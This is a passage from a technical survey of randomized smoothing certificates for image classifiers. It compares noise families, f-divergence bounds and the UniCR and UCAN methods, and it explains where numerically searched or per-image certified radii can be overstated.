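| l2, centre-weighted noise | 46 | 25 | 16 | 11 |

The gains on ImageNet are similar in size, for example from 37% to 39% at an l2 radius of 1.0. Across both datasets and both norms, they range from 1 to 4 percentage points.

The thin-shell argument doesn't explain these gains, because the noise in the experiments was no closer to the image. The CIFAR-10 experiments used k = 500 for l2, with a larger σ to keep the typical length of the noise the same. In the example, the length is still about 27.7, and its standard deviation rises only from 0.35 to 0.39. The noise would fill the space around the image only if k were within a few units of d.

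The radius for a given p_A can't have grown either. Consider a base classifier whose decision depends only on v·z, the noise's component along the shift. For round noise of this length in thousands of dimensions, v·z is almost exactly Gaussian, so this classifier loses its majority at a distance of about σ₀Φ⁻¹(p_A), where σ₀ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise being replaced. A certificate must cover this classifier, so the l2 radius can't be noticeably larger than the Gaussian one. Sampling error should have made it smaller, since the Gaussian baseline uses an exact formula. Any gain would therefore have to come from a higher p_A, and it is hard to see why a network would recognise images better under noise that is almost the same as Gaussian noise.

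Yang and colleagues tested exponential noise from the same family in their l2 experiments, where it only matched Gaussian noise. When they computed its radii at equal variance, the peak at the centre only ever reduced the radii. They found no evidence for the "soap-bubble hypothesis", their name for the thin-shell argument, which they took from the title of an earlier version of the work by Zhang and colleagues.

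For l1, the choice of network and noise shape matters more than the extra factor. At radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10, centre-weighted noise reaches 51%, which is below Yang and colleagues' results for both Laplace and uniform noise.

### Mixed-norm noise for l-infinity

Because round noise certifies only small l-infinity radii in high dimensions, Zhang and colleagues tried two alternatives. The first uses the l-infinity norm throughout, with density proportional to ‖z‖_∞^(−k) exp(−‖z‖_∞²/2σ²). They prove that if the noise stays small enough for a network to classify the image, the discrepancy approaches its maximum value of λ as d grows, and the bound becomes useless.

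The second family is the mixed-norm noise in the table of theorems. Its density multiplies the Gaussian factor by a factor that depends on the l-infinity norm. Among noise vectors of equal length, this favours those without any very large coordinate, which lie closer to the diagonals of the cube. Noise that reaches further along the diagonals should overlap more with its shifted copy when an attacker moves the image in such a direction. In a five-dimensional example with a simple known classifier, the mixed-norm noise gave a better trade-off than the other two families.

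On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues compared it with Gaussian noise on networks that Salman and colleagues had trained adversarially:

| Certified accuracy (%) at l-infinity radius | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 | 10/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 58 | 42 | 31 | 25 | 18 | 13 |
| mixed-norm noise | 60 | 47 | 38 | 32 | 23 | 17 |

The rise from 25% to 32% at 8/255 is much larger than the gains for l1 and l2. They obtained no non-trivial l-infinity results on ImageNet, which they attribute to the dimension.

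The CIFAR-10 result is surprising because mixed-norm noise can't give a larger l-infinity radius for the same p_A. The worst-case base classifier for Gaussian noise looks only at the total brightness of the image. The mixed-norm noise is symmetric between positive and negative values, so the sum of its 3,072 coordinates is very nearly Gaussian. Zhang and colleagues also match its typical length to that of the Gaussian noise, so the sum has nearly the same variance. The brightness classifier therefore fails at about the same l-infinity distance under both noises, σ₀Φ⁻¹(p_A)/√d, and the other classifiers that the certificate must cover can only make the radius smaller.

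If the certificates are correct, the networks must have classified images much more reliably under the mixed-norm noise than under Gaussian noise. Certified accuracy at 8/255 with mixed-norm noise is about the same as at 6/255 with Gaussian noise. At σ = 1, a Gaussian certificate of 6/255 requires a p_A of 0.904 and one of 8/255 requires 0.959, so p_A would have to rise by at least that much on many images. Zhang and colleagues don't report p_A separately. Such a rise would be at odds with Yang and colleagues' finding that accuracy fell when the test noise differed from the training noise, though they didn't try mixed-norm noise.

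Their finding that spherical noise beats cubic noise for l-infinity is consistent with the failure of the first alternative. Only the original experiment supports the gain from mixed-norm noise, and their finding neither confirms nor refutes it. Reporting p_A for the same images under both noises would be a simple check of that gain.

### Certificates from f-divergences

Dvijotham and colleagues, whose framework came up in the previous section, address the same problem from the side of the noise. An f-divergence measures how far one distribution is from another by averaging a convex function f, with f(1) = 0, of their likelihood ratio:

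$$D_f(q'\,\|\,q) = \int q(z)\, f\Big(\frac{q'(z)}{q(z)}\Big)\,dz.$$

The best-known example is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, with f(t) = t ln t. To certify a radius r, one first finds the largest divergence that any shift of size up to r can cause. One then checks whether the label keeps its majority under every distribution within that divergence of the original noise, including those that are not shifted copies of it.

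The second step is a small convex problem, which Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, write in terms of just three numbers: the vote shares of the winner, the runner-up and all other labels. With the other labels grouped together, it comes down to one comparison. The radius is safe if

$$\max_{\|v\|_p\le r} D_f\big(q(\cdot - v)\,\|\,q\big) \;<\; D_f\big((\tfrac12,\tfrac12)\,\|\,(p_A,\,1-p_A)\big).$$

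The right side is the smallest divergence that could turn a vote share of p_A into a tie. For the KL divergence, it equals −½ ln(4p_A(1 − p_A)). *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) takes this formula from Dvijotham and colleagues.

Shifting Gaussian noise by v causes a KL divergence of ‖v‖₂²/(2σ²), so the certified l2 radius is

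$$R = \sigma\sqrt{-\ln\big(4p_A(1-p_A)\big)}.$$

With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the KL radius is 0.898, compared with the exact 1.163. The loss is about 20% when p_A is near 1/2 and reaches 25% when all 100,000 noisy copies agree. The Rényi divergences, which include KL as a limiting case, give a slightly larger radius, at best 0.954 in this example. For Laplace noise in l1 the loss is larger, with a KL radius of 0.896 compared with the exact 1.383.

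The certificate is looser because it covers too many distributions. A single divergence is one average of the likelihood ratio, and many distributions have the same average as the shifted noise but give the winning label fewer votes. Using the hockey-stick divergences, ∫ max(0, q(z − v) − λq(z)) dz, for all values of λ removes this looseness. This integral equals the discrepancy of Zhang and colleagues minus (λ − 1), so the two methods give the same bound. Dvijotham and colleagues found these divergences hard to estimate and used them only for Gaussian noise. They also have a slower version that uses more information than p_A.

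In exchange for smaller radii, the KL divergence makes the worst direction much easier to find. If the coordinates of the noise are independent, the divergence is a sum of one term per coordinate. For Laplace noise each term is |v_i|/b + exp(−|v_i|/b) − 1, and one only has to find the largest value of this sum in an lp ball. Each term is also at most v_i²/(2b²), which gives an l2 radius of at least

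$$R_2 \ge b\sqrt{-\ln\big(4p_A(1-p_A)\big)}.$$

With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99 this is 0.635, while the differential method guaranteed only 0.484 for the same noise. For l-infinity, the KL certificate is about 0.0115, compared with roughly 0.015 from the differential method. The KL divergence gives Laplace noise a proven radius in every lp norm with very little work. It can't do the same for uniform noise, because any shift puts some of the noise where there was none before and makes the divergence infinite. Total variation distance gives the exact bound for uniform noise instead.

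The same property has kept the framework in use for problems where nobody can work out the likelihood ratios. *CRFL* (2021) applies the KL certificate to a model trained jointly by many parties, adding the noise to the model's parameters. Rosenfeld and colleagues use it against attackers who flip training labels. Rose and Oprea combine random subsets of the training data with Gaussian, Laplace or uniform noise. The resulting mixture has so many components that a direct Neyman-Pearson calculation is generally infeasible. They can still bound its divergence using the divergences of its components, and so certify against lp changes to the training examples.

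## Searching numerically for the smallest dangerous perturbation

The dual method computes the Neyman-Pearson bound by sampling, but it still requires a proof of which shift is the worst. UniCR, the framework of Hong and colleagues, replaces that proof with a numerical search for the shortest shift on the edge of the certified region. It works with any continuous noise density and any p above 0. The resulting radius is an estimate, because the search can miss the worst direction.

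### The edge of the region as two conditions

With the losing labels grouped together, a shift v lies on the edge of the certified region if some threshold t satisfies

$$\mathbb{P}_{z\sim q}\left(\frac{q(z-v)}{q(z)} \le t\right) = p_A, \qquad \mathbb{P}_{z\sim q}\left(\frac{q(z)}{q(z+v)} \le t\right) = \frac12.$$

Both equations concern the points with likelihood ratio at most t, which the worst base classifier assigns to the winning label. The left equation sets t so that these points have probability p_A under the unshifted noise. In the right equation, z + v is a draw of the shifted noise and q(z)/q(z + v) is the likelihood ratio at that point, so the probability is the share of votes the winning label has after the shift. Together the equations mean that W(p_A, v) = 1/2. Hong and colleagues also give a version with a separate bound for the runner-up, which needs a second threshold.

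The conditions are useful in practice because one can estimate both probabilities for any density by drawing noise and evaluating the density, but they add nothing to the theory of the Neyman-Pearson bound.

### The search

UniCR works as follows:

1. Run the network on noisy copies of the image to get a lower bound on p_A, as in the standard procedure.
2. Pick a trial shift v, draw samples of the noise and compute q(z − v)/q(z) at each. Set t to the value that a share p_A of the samples do not exceed.
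3. Compute q(z)/q(z + v) at each sample and count the share at or below t. If the share is above 1/2, v is inside the region.
4. Lengthen or shorten v, without turning it, until the share is 1/2. Once one length is inside the region and another is outside, a binary search finds the edge.
5. Turn v and repeat steps 2 to 4, looking for a direction that reaches the edge at a smaller lp size.

Suppose the Gaussian noise has σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99, and the trial shift changes one coordinate. With exact probabilities, a shift of length 1 leaves 0.628 of the votes and a shift of length 2 leaves 0.047, so the radius is between 1 and 2. Lengths of 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125 leave 0.250, 0.431 and 0.530, and the search converges to the exact radius of 1.163.

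For step 5, Hong and colleagues use particle swarm optimisation, a general-purpose search method from 1995. It keeps a group of trial shifts and moves each one towards a mixture of its own best position so far and the group's best. A position is better if its shift, scaled to the edge, has a smaller lp size. In the Gaussian example, a shift along one axis and a shift divided equally between two coordinates both reach the edge at an l2 size of 1.163, but their l1 sizes are 1.163 and 1.64. A swarm that minimises l1 size therefore tends to move towards an axis.

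The starting positions matter because a swarm can't explore thousands of dimensions evenly. For every finite p, Hong and colleagues start with a shift of a single coordinate, and for l-infinity with an equal shift of all coordinates. With Gaussian noise, these are the worst directions for p up to 2 and for l-infinity. For finite p above 2, the worst direction is the diagonal, where all coordinates shift equally, so the swarm has to move there from an axis. For noise without symmetry, Hong and colleagues recommend more particles and more iterations.

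The main experiments use 1,000 samples on MNIST and ImageNet and 4,000 on CIFAR-10, compared with the usual 100,000. Finding a radius takes less than 10 seconds per image on average. For a fixed noise distribution, one could run the search once for a range of p_A values and store the results, as in the level-set method.

### Agreement with known radii

Hong and colleagues compared their estimates with published radii over a range of p_A. The estimates closely follow the exact curves for Gaussian noise in l2 and l-infinity and for Laplace noise in l1. They are far above the looser radius of Lecuyer and colleagues.

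They propose using the search to check whether other published radii are tight. In the Pareto case, the estimate exceeded the radius of Yang and colleagues, and the exact one-dimensional calculation given earlier supports the estimate. But an estimate above a published radius can mean either that the published radius is too small or that the search missed the worst direction. The Gaussian and Laplace curves don't test whether the search can find the worst direction, because the swarm starts there.

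Hong and colleagues also varied p at p_A = 0.9 and found that the radius hardly changes up to p = 2 and then falls, as the conversion formula predicts for Gaussian noise. For Laplace noise and mixtures containing it, the search found no l2 or l-infinity radius when p_A was low. They connect this with the difficulty of deriving such radii by hand. But for Laplace noise, the search missed radii that exist, since the differential method gives a positive radius in both norms for every p_A above 1/2.

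### Tuning one noise for the whole classifier

Since UniCR returns a radius for any density, one can also use it to look for a better one. Hong and colleagues do this in two ways. In the first, C-OPT, they use the same noise for training and certifying every image, and pick the noise with the best overall result.

The overall robustness score is the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, using the best σ at each radius. For a single σ, this area is the average certified radius, with misclassified images given a radius of zero.

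Their search covers generalised normal noise, whose density in each coordinate is proportional to exp(−|t/α|^β). This noise is Laplace at β = 1, Gaussian at β = 2, and approaches uniform as β grows. For each of 14 values of β, they trained a small fully connected network on MNIST and certified 1,000 test images, with σ between 0.12 and 1. The table shows some of the scores, and its last two columns compare the l2 scores with a theoretical prediction.

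| β | l1 score | l2 score | l-infinity score | l2 score relative to Gaussian | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.614 | 0.000 | 0.011 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 2.835 | 1.037 | 0.042 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| 1 (Laplace) | 2.745 | 1.595 | 0.064 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 1.5 | 2.425 | 2.088 | 0.084 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 2 (Gaussian) | 2.262 | 2.198 | 0.0879 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.25 | 2.221 | 2.208 | 0.0880 | 1.004 | 0.994 |
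| 3 | 2.068 | 2.066 | 0.083 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 1.893 | 1.730 | 0.069 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

The best exponent was 0.75 for l1 and 2.25 for l2 and l-infinity. Hong and colleagues conclude that Laplace noise is not optimal for l1 and that Gaussian noise is not optimal for l2 or l-infinity.

The l1 ranking depends on how easy MNIST is. As Hong and colleagues note, p_A is always high there, and heavier-tailed noise gives larger l1 radii when p_A is high. With 1,000 samples and an error rate of 0.001, the bound on p_A can't exceed 0.993, which at σ = 1 limits the l1 radius to 3.03 for Laplace noise and 2.46 for Gaussian noise. Both scores are a little over 90% of these limits, so the difference between them comes almost entirely from the radius formulas. Yang and colleagues found that uniform noise certifies more images than Laplace noise on the harder CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On MNIST, β = 5, the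 exponent closest to uniform noise, has the lowest l1 score.

The prediction for l2 comes from a shift along the diagonal. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is then a sum of many small independent terms, so it is nearly Gaussian, and the label can lose its majority at an l2 distance of about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p_A)}{\sqrt I},$$

where I is the average squared slope of the log-density of one coordinate, known as the Fisher information. The scores follow this prediction closely, which is good evidence for the search. A swarm that had stayed on an axis would have given Laplace noise the same radius in l2 as in l1. At β = 0.5 the Fisher information is infinite, so the score falls to almost nothing.

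However, the same formula casts doubt on the conclusion about Gaussian noise. For a given σ, Gaussian noise has the smallest Fisher information, so in high dimensions no other independent noise can have a noticeably larger l2 radius at the same p_A. The radius at β = 2.25 should be 0.6% smaller than the Gaussian one, but the measured score is 0.4% larger (2.208 compared with 2.198). The network may have recognised the digits slightly better under this noise, or the difference may be due to chance. For Gaussian noise, the exact l1 and l2 radii are identical, yet their scores differ by 0.063, more than six times the 0.010 difference here. The l-infinity scores, 0.0880 and 0.0879, are even closer.

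### Tuning the noise for each image

The other approach, I-OPT, keeps a network trained with standard noise and adjusts α and β separately for each test image. It changes one parameter by a small step, keeps the change if the estimated radius grows, and stops when no step helps. Each step needs a new estimate of p_A because it changes the noise.

On 500 CIFAR-10 images, I-OPT raised certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 0.5 from 38.6% to 48.4%. The Gaussian baseline is lower than the 43% that Zhang and colleagues measured with the networks of Cohen and colleagues:

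| Certified accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 at l2 radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, Hong and colleagues | 38.6 | 17.4 | 8.6 | 3.4 |
| noise tuned for each image | 48.4 | 26.8 | 16.6 | 6.8 |
| Gaussian noise, Zhang and colleagues | 43 | 23 | 14 | 10 |

Using 4,000 samples instead of 100,000 explains part of the gap. To certify a radius of 0.5 with σ = 0.5, the lower bound on p_A must reach 0.841. This requires the observed share of samples in the top class to be about 0.845 with 100,000 samples and about 0.859 with 4,000. The increase is equivalent to raising the required radius from 0.51 to 0.54. Zhang and colleagues report that certified accuracy falls from 60% at radius 0.25 to 43% at 0.5 and 34% at 0.75. At that rate, the smaller sample accounts for one to two of the missing 4.4 points. The choice of 500 images adds a standard error of about 2.2 points,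 which could explain the rest.

These explanations don't account for the gap at radius 2.0, where the baseline is 3.4% instead of 10%. The smaller sample lowers it by only about one point, and the remaining difference is too large to be due to chance, so the networks were probably weaker. Compared with the stronger Gaussian baseline, the tuned noise certifies about five points more at radius 0.5 and about three points less at 2.0.

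Much of the gain may come from choosing the amount of noise for each image, since changing α or β also changes σ. Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, list results for a method by Alfarra and colleagues that tunes only the variance of Gaussian noise for each image. That method certifies 53% of CIFAR-10 images at an l2 radius of 0.5 and 32% at 1.0, more than I-OPT at both radii.

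The other comparisons also show gains, some of them over weak baselines:

| Data and norm | Radius | Fixed noise (%) | Tuned noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l1 | 0.5 | 39.2 | 45.8 |
| CIFAR-10, l1 | 1.0 | 17.2 | 22.4 |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 2/255 | 43.6 | 53.4 |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 8/255 | 5.6 | 13.2 |
| ImageNet, l1 | 1.0 | 45.6 | 49.6 |
| ImageNet, l2 | 1.0 | 44.2 | 49.0 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity | 1/255 | 34.2 | 38.2 |

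The fixed noise is Laplace for CIFAR-10 in l1 and Gaussian elsewhere. At an l1 radius of 0.5, even the results with tuned noise are well below those Yang and colleagues reported in 2020 for both Laplace and uniform noise.

On ImageNet, the baseline certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 2.5 is zero, because 1,000 samples can't certify more than 2.46 at σ = 1. Zhang and colleagues measured 15% for Gaussian noise at that radius. After tuning, the average l2 radius over all images rose only from 0.95 to 0.98. Among the 20% of images with the largest radii, the average fell from 2.43 to 2.36, although the tuning started from Gaussian noise and should have kept only improvements. A search error of about 3% would explain the fall, and that is as large as the overall gain.

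I-OPT can also certify a network trained without noise. With Gaussian noise at σ = 0.35, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network had a certified accuracy of 10.6% at radius 0, about the rate of random guessing. Hong and colleagues report 98.8% when the noise is tuned for each image. The tuning can always shrink the noise until the network's prediction stops changing, but this also shrinks the certified radius. Certified accuracy falls to 46.0% at an l2 radius of 0.1 and 9.8% at 0.5.

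### The comparison with earlier methods

Hong and colleagues summarise seven earlier methods in a table that makes UniCR look more distinctive than it is. Several entries need correcting:

| Method | Entry in the comparison | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Lecuyer and colleagues | any lp norm, loose | "loose" is right for Gaussian noise in l2, where Cohen and colleagues proved a larger radius |
| Cohen and colleagues | l2 only, tight | the conversion formula gives a tight radius in every lp norm |
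| Teng and colleagues | Laplace noise, l1 only, tight | correct, though other methods give the same noise radii in other norms |
| Dvijotham and colleagues | noise constrained by an f-divergence, loose | the constraint applies to the distributions the certificate covers, not to the noise, and hockey-stick divergences make the bound exact |
| Croce and Hein | ReLU networks, p ≥ 1, loose | the radius can be loose for a given network, but the hull formula is exact for the two radii it starts from |
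| Yang and colleagues | tight in any lp norm, noise not optimisable | many radii are only lower bounds, and the Wulff crystal theory does optimise the noise |
| Zhang and colleagues | no case-by-case analysis, noise not optimisable | each noise family needs a proof of its worst shift, and the parameter k is there to be tuned |

The entry for Zhang and colleagues is the most useful for judging what UniCR adds, because the search for the worst direction is the main difference between the two methods. UniCR's entry describes the method as free from analysis, but its starting positions come from symmetries that the earlier papers had studied.

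### Noise that varies from pixel to pixel

The 2025 paper by Hong, Kundu and colleagues, from the same group, describes UniCR as certifying "approximately". The paper's own method, UCAN, uses proven radii instead and extends them to noise with a different scale in each coordinate.

Suppose a known certificate gives an lp radius R for noise ε. UCAN multiplies coordinate i of the noise by σ_i and may add a fixed offset μ. Adding this noise for the base classifier f is the same as adding the original noise for another classifier, which rescales its input before passing it to f. The known certificate holds for any base classifier, so it holds for that one too. In the original coordinates, the prediction can't change as long as

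$$\Big\|\Big(\frac{v_1}{\sigma_1},\dots,\frac{v_d}{\sigma_d}\Big)\Big\|_p < R.$$

The certified lp radius is therefore at least R times the smallest σ_i. For Gaussian noise, this bound is exact in l1 and l2 but underestimates the l-infinity radius. The certified region is now an ellipsoid, and the largest cube inside it has an l-infinity radius of r/√(Σ1/σ_i²), where r is the l2 radius before rescaling. If half the σ_i are 1 and half are 2, this radius is 26% larger than the bound.

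UCAN can set the noise scales with a fixed pattern that puts less noise at the centre of the image, learn one set for the whole dataset, or use a small network to choose scales and offsets for each image. The fixed patterns and dataset-wide scales improved certified accuracy at a given l2 radius only slightly, and on CIFAR-10 the fixed patterns lowered it. The smallest scale limits the radius, so more noise elsewhere helps only if the base classifier also becomes more accurate.

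The large gains come from choosing the noise for each image. On CIFAR-10, Hong, Kundu and colleagues report 68% certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 2.0, compared with 27% for the best earlier method they list. At an l-infinity radius of 8/255, they report 70%, compared with 32% for Zhang and colleagues. These experiments use the standard 100,000 samples, and choosing the noise increases the average running time per ImageNet image only from 27.09 to 27.43 seconds.

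But these certificates assume that the scales and offset chosen for the clean image stay fixed when an attacker changes the image. A deployed system receives only the changed image and would choose them again. For example, the small network could recognise a cat and choose an offset that turns every cat image into the same standard picture of a cat. Almost every noisy copy would then get the label "cat", so the certified radius would be large. An attacker who made the small network recognise a dog instead would change the offset and therefore the answer. The certificate would still hold, but only for the old offset. The paper reports that its network produces large offsets to compensate for high noise.

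Hong, Kundu and colleagues argue that fixing the noise at the clean image makes the certificate sound. This is true for the smoothed classifier with that noise, but it doesn't cover a system that chooses noise for each input it receives. Earlier methods that chose noise for each image dealt with this by storing the noise settings or fixing them in advance, which reduced performance somewhat. UniCR's I-OPT has the same problem. The 68% and 70% are therefore not comparable with certified accuracies for a classifier that uses the same noise for every input.

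UCAN also leaves UniCR's original task unfinished. Its experiments outside l2 use noises with known radius formulas, and its l2 experiments omit non-Gaussian noise because no suitable theory exists, although UniCR was meant to make such theory unnecessary. Other recent work also relies on closed formulas. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds*, a 2023 paper on several norms at once, gives the Gaussian certificate for l2 and the uniform-noise certificate for l1. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) tries to avoid using a single noise variance for all inputs, but still uses Gaussian noise and the l2 norm. It uses a diffusion model to remove noise from each noisy copy before classification.

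## When a numerically searched radius is not a guarantee

UniCR searches numerically for the worst direction instead of proving which one it is. For a direction u, let ρ(u) be the lp size at which a shift in that direction leaves the certified region. The certified radius is the smallest ρ(u) over all directions, and the search returns the smallest value it has found. Apart from sampling error, this value can't be smaller than the certified radius, so if the search misses the minimum, the reported radius is too large.

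Most other approximations in this field are conservative. A poor λ in the dual method, a coarse level-set table or a poor search for the best noise level gives a smaller radius than necessary. *Towards Large Certified Radius in Randomized Smoothing using Quasiconcave Optimization* (Kung and Chen, 2024) uses binary search to find the σ that gives each image the largest Gaussian radius. The search assumes that the radius rises with σ to a single peak and then falls, which held for at least 90% of the images tested on each of four networks. On the other images the search may choose a poor σ, but the radius it returns is still valid for a classifier that uses that σ.

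A search over directions can greatly overestimate the radius, as an invented example shows. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction except one weak direction, which has a standard deviation of 0.05 and isn't aligned with any coordinate axis. With p_A = 0.99, the exact l2 radius is 0.116. If a shift's direction has a component c along the weak one, the shift is certified up to a length of 1.163/√(1 + 99c²). In 3,072 dimensions, c² is about 1/3,072 for a random direction, which gives a radius of 1.14. The smallest radius from a thousand random directions is still about 1.0, almost nine times the true value. Gaussian noise has a formula for the radius, so this case doesn't need a search, but noise without a formula could also have a weak direction.

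Hong and colleagues write that the radius is "tight if achieving the optimality", and their confidence analysis assumes that the search has achieved it. They also say that the minimum is hard to find in a high-dimensional space and concede that UniCR "may not strictly satisfy certified robustness all the time".

The binary search along a single direction also needs a condition, because it can miss the edge of the safe region if the ray crosses it more than once. The reflection argument of Zhang and colleagues rules this out for noise that is symmetric and becomes less dense as any coordinate moves away from zero, which includes all the noises that Hong and colleagues tested. The search can fail for other noise, such as one-dimensional noise spread evenly over ten intervals of length 1, with gaps of length 1 between them. At p_A = 0.99 the exact radius is 0.49. A shift of 1 moves every interval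 into a gap, but a shift of 2 lines nine of them up again and is safe. A search that starts at length 2 and doubles it until the label loses its majority would therefore settle on a radius of 8.15.

### The evidence that the search works

Hong and colleagues defend the search by appealing to symmetry, comparing their radii with known ones, and testing the radii against real attacks.

Symmetry is enough to determine the worst perturbation direction only when the noise is spherically symmetric. Hong and colleagues draw the noise in each coordinate independently, and the Gaussian is the only such noise that is also spherically symmetric. For the others, such as uniform noise on a cube, symmetry does not determine whether the worst direction is along an axis, along a diagonal or somewhere in between.

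Agreement with proven curves is good evidence that the sampling and the binary search work, but not that the swarm can find the worst direction, since it starts there. Hong and colleagues also report that, for several noises, the radius is about the same for every p up to 2, and take this as agreement with Yang and colleagues. Equal l1 and l2 radii are correct for Gaussian noise. For other independent noises, they can be a sign that the search failed, because a search that never left the axis would also produce equal radii. For example, for Laplace noise with σ = 1 and p_A = 0.9, the l1 radius is 1.14 and the l2 radius is at most about 0.91.

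Hong and colleagues computed a radius for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and ran six attacks with perturbations of exactly that size. One of the six was plain Gaussian noise, and they rescaled the output of every attack but one to the required size. No prediction changed, whether the radius came from UniCR or from a proven formula. A label change would have refuted the radius, so the test could have exposed a gross error, but finding none doesn't confirm the radius. Cullen and colleagues define a valid radius as one below the distance to the nearest input with a different label. For a real network, this distance is usually well above the certified radius, which has to allow for the worst base classifier. A reported radius can therefore be much too large without any attack changing the prediction.

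A more thorough search can find real failures. In *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) studied a CIFAR-10 classifier that discards noisy copies on which it has low confidence, then puts the vote share among the remaining copies into the Gaussian formula. They selected 128 images without looking at the model's output. For 12 of them, they found a label change inside the claimed radius and confirmed it with fresh samples.

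### A check with two directions

You can test a searched radius without an attack by computing ρ(u) for two directions, a single axis and a long diagonal. The calculation below, which is not from Hong and colleagues, uses Laplace noise with σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and d = 3,072.

Along an axis only one coordinate of the noise matters, so the edge is at the known l1 radius, 1.383.

Along the diagonal, a shift of l2 size s moves each coordinate by s/√d. The log-likelihood ratio is then a sum of 3,072 small terms, so it is nearly Gaussian, as in the prediction for the MNIST scores, and its spread depends on the Fisher information I. For Laplace noise of scale λ = σ/√2 = 0.354, the slope of the log-density is always 1/λ or −1/λ, so I, the average squared slope, is 1/λ² = 8. For Gaussian noise with the same σ, I = 1/σ² = 4.

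Write m = s√I. Under the unshifted noise, the logarithm has mean −m²/2 and standard deviation m. Under the shifted noise, the mean is +m²/2 and the standard deviation is again m. Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1/√I would give exactly these values, so

$$W(p_A, v) \approx \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - s\sqrt I\big),$$

and the edge is at

$$s = \frac{\Phi^{-1}(p_A)}{\sqrt I} = \frac{2.326}{2.828} = 0.82.$$

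Searching along an axis therefore overstates the l2 radius by at least two thirds. A diagonal shift of l2 size 1.383 changes each colour value by 6.4 levels out of 255, but in the worst case it leaves the winning label with about 6% of the votes.

The estimate of 0.82 rests on two approximations. Using the exact mean and variance of each term instead of leading-order approximations changes it to 0.83. As a second check, suppose the base classifier counts how many of the 3,072 colour values lie above those of the clean image, and returns the winning label unless the count exceeds about 1,600. With unshifted Laplace noise, each value is equally likely to be above or below, so the label wins 99% of the votes. Raising every colour value by 0.0152, or 3.9 levels, increases the chance of being above from 0.5 to 0.521. The average count then reaches 1,600 and the label loses its majority. The l2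 size of this shift is 0.84, so no l2 certificate based on p_A alone can exceed 0.84. Image networks don't decide by counting in this way, so real attacks would be unlikely to reveal the error.

The same two directions give a quick check for other norms:

| Norm | Edge along an axis | Edge along the diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| l1 | 1.383 | 46 |
| l2 | 1.383 | 0.82 |
| l-infinity | 1.383 | 0.015 |

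The radius can't be larger than the smaller entry in each row. For l2, nearly every other direction behaves like the diagonal. Dong, Su and Zhang (2021) prove this for a broad class of log-concave noises that includes Laplace noise, in *A Central Limit Theorem for Differentially Private Query Answering*. They study privacy, where noise has to hide a small change in a dataset, but the mathematical question is again how well one can tell shifted noise from unshifted noise. As the dimension grows, the answer approaches the one for Gaussian noise in all but a vanishing fraction of directions. They give a shift of a single coordinate as an exception. *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Differentially Private PCA* (2025) traces the exceptions to a theorem of Sudakov, which says that most but not all one-dimensional projections of a high-dimensional random vector are nearly Gaussian.

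UniCR's swarm thus starts its l2 search in one of the few directions that give the wrong answer for Laplace noise. It evidently moved away from that direction on MNIST, since the scores matched the Fisher-information prediction. A random start would have been better for l2 but much worse for l1, where a random direction reaches the edge at an l1 norm of about 36 instead of 1.383.

Checking two directions can disprove a radius but not certify it. Dong and colleagues warn that their theorem is not a valid privacy guarantee, because a guarantee must also hold in the exceptional directions.

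### Sampling error

Even in the right direction, UniCR has to estimate two vote shares by sampling. Hong and colleagues control the error with the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality. It says that a distribution function F_n estimated from n samples differs from the true F by more than Δ anywhere with probability at most

$$2e^{-2n\Delta^2}.$$

The paper sets Δ = 0.1 and notes that the failure probability is negligible with about 400 samples or more, so the estimated shares are almost certainly within 0.1 of the true ones. But the search treats the estimates as exact and never subtracts the 0.1.

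To get a valid radius, one has to allow for the tolerance twice. The threshold t must be low enough that the points below it have a true probability of at most p_A, so one sets it at an estimated share of p_A − Δ. After the shift, the estimated share must be at least 1/2 + Δ. For Gaussian noise, if the estimates happen to be accurate, this certifies a radius of

$$\sigma\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A - \Delta) - \Phi^{-1}(\tfrac12 + \Delta)\Big).$$

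With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the exact radius is 1.163. If each estimated distribution may fail with probability 0.001, the radii are:

| Samples | Tolerance Δ | Valid radius |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.087 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 0.062 | 0.65 |
| 4,000 | 0.031 | 0.83 |
| 100,000 | 0.006 | 1.06 |

At the tolerance of 0.1 in the published analysis, the valid radius is 0.49. With 1,000 samples and σ = 1, no radius could exceed 1.33 even if every noisy copy got the same label. Hong and colleagues used 1,000 samples on ImageNet, with networks trained at σ of at most 1, and reported certified accuracy at l2 radii up to 2.5. Many of those radii may well be correct, but this analysis doesn't establish them.

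The typical error is much smaller than the tolerance. In the Gaussian example with 1,000 samples, the estimated radius has a standard error of about 0.06, but without a correction the estimate is too large about half the time. The swarm reduces this risk somewhat, because choosing the smallest of many noisy estimates lowers the result.

As with the dual method, drawing more noise samples would remedy this with little extra computation. With 10 million samples, the valid radius in the example would be 1.15.

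### Ties in the likelihood ratio

UniCR's boundary conditions require a threshold t such that the likelihood ratio is at most t with probability exactly p_A. If the ratio takes some value with positive probability, the probability that it is at most t jumps when t reaches that value, and no threshold meets the requirement if p_A falls inside the jump.

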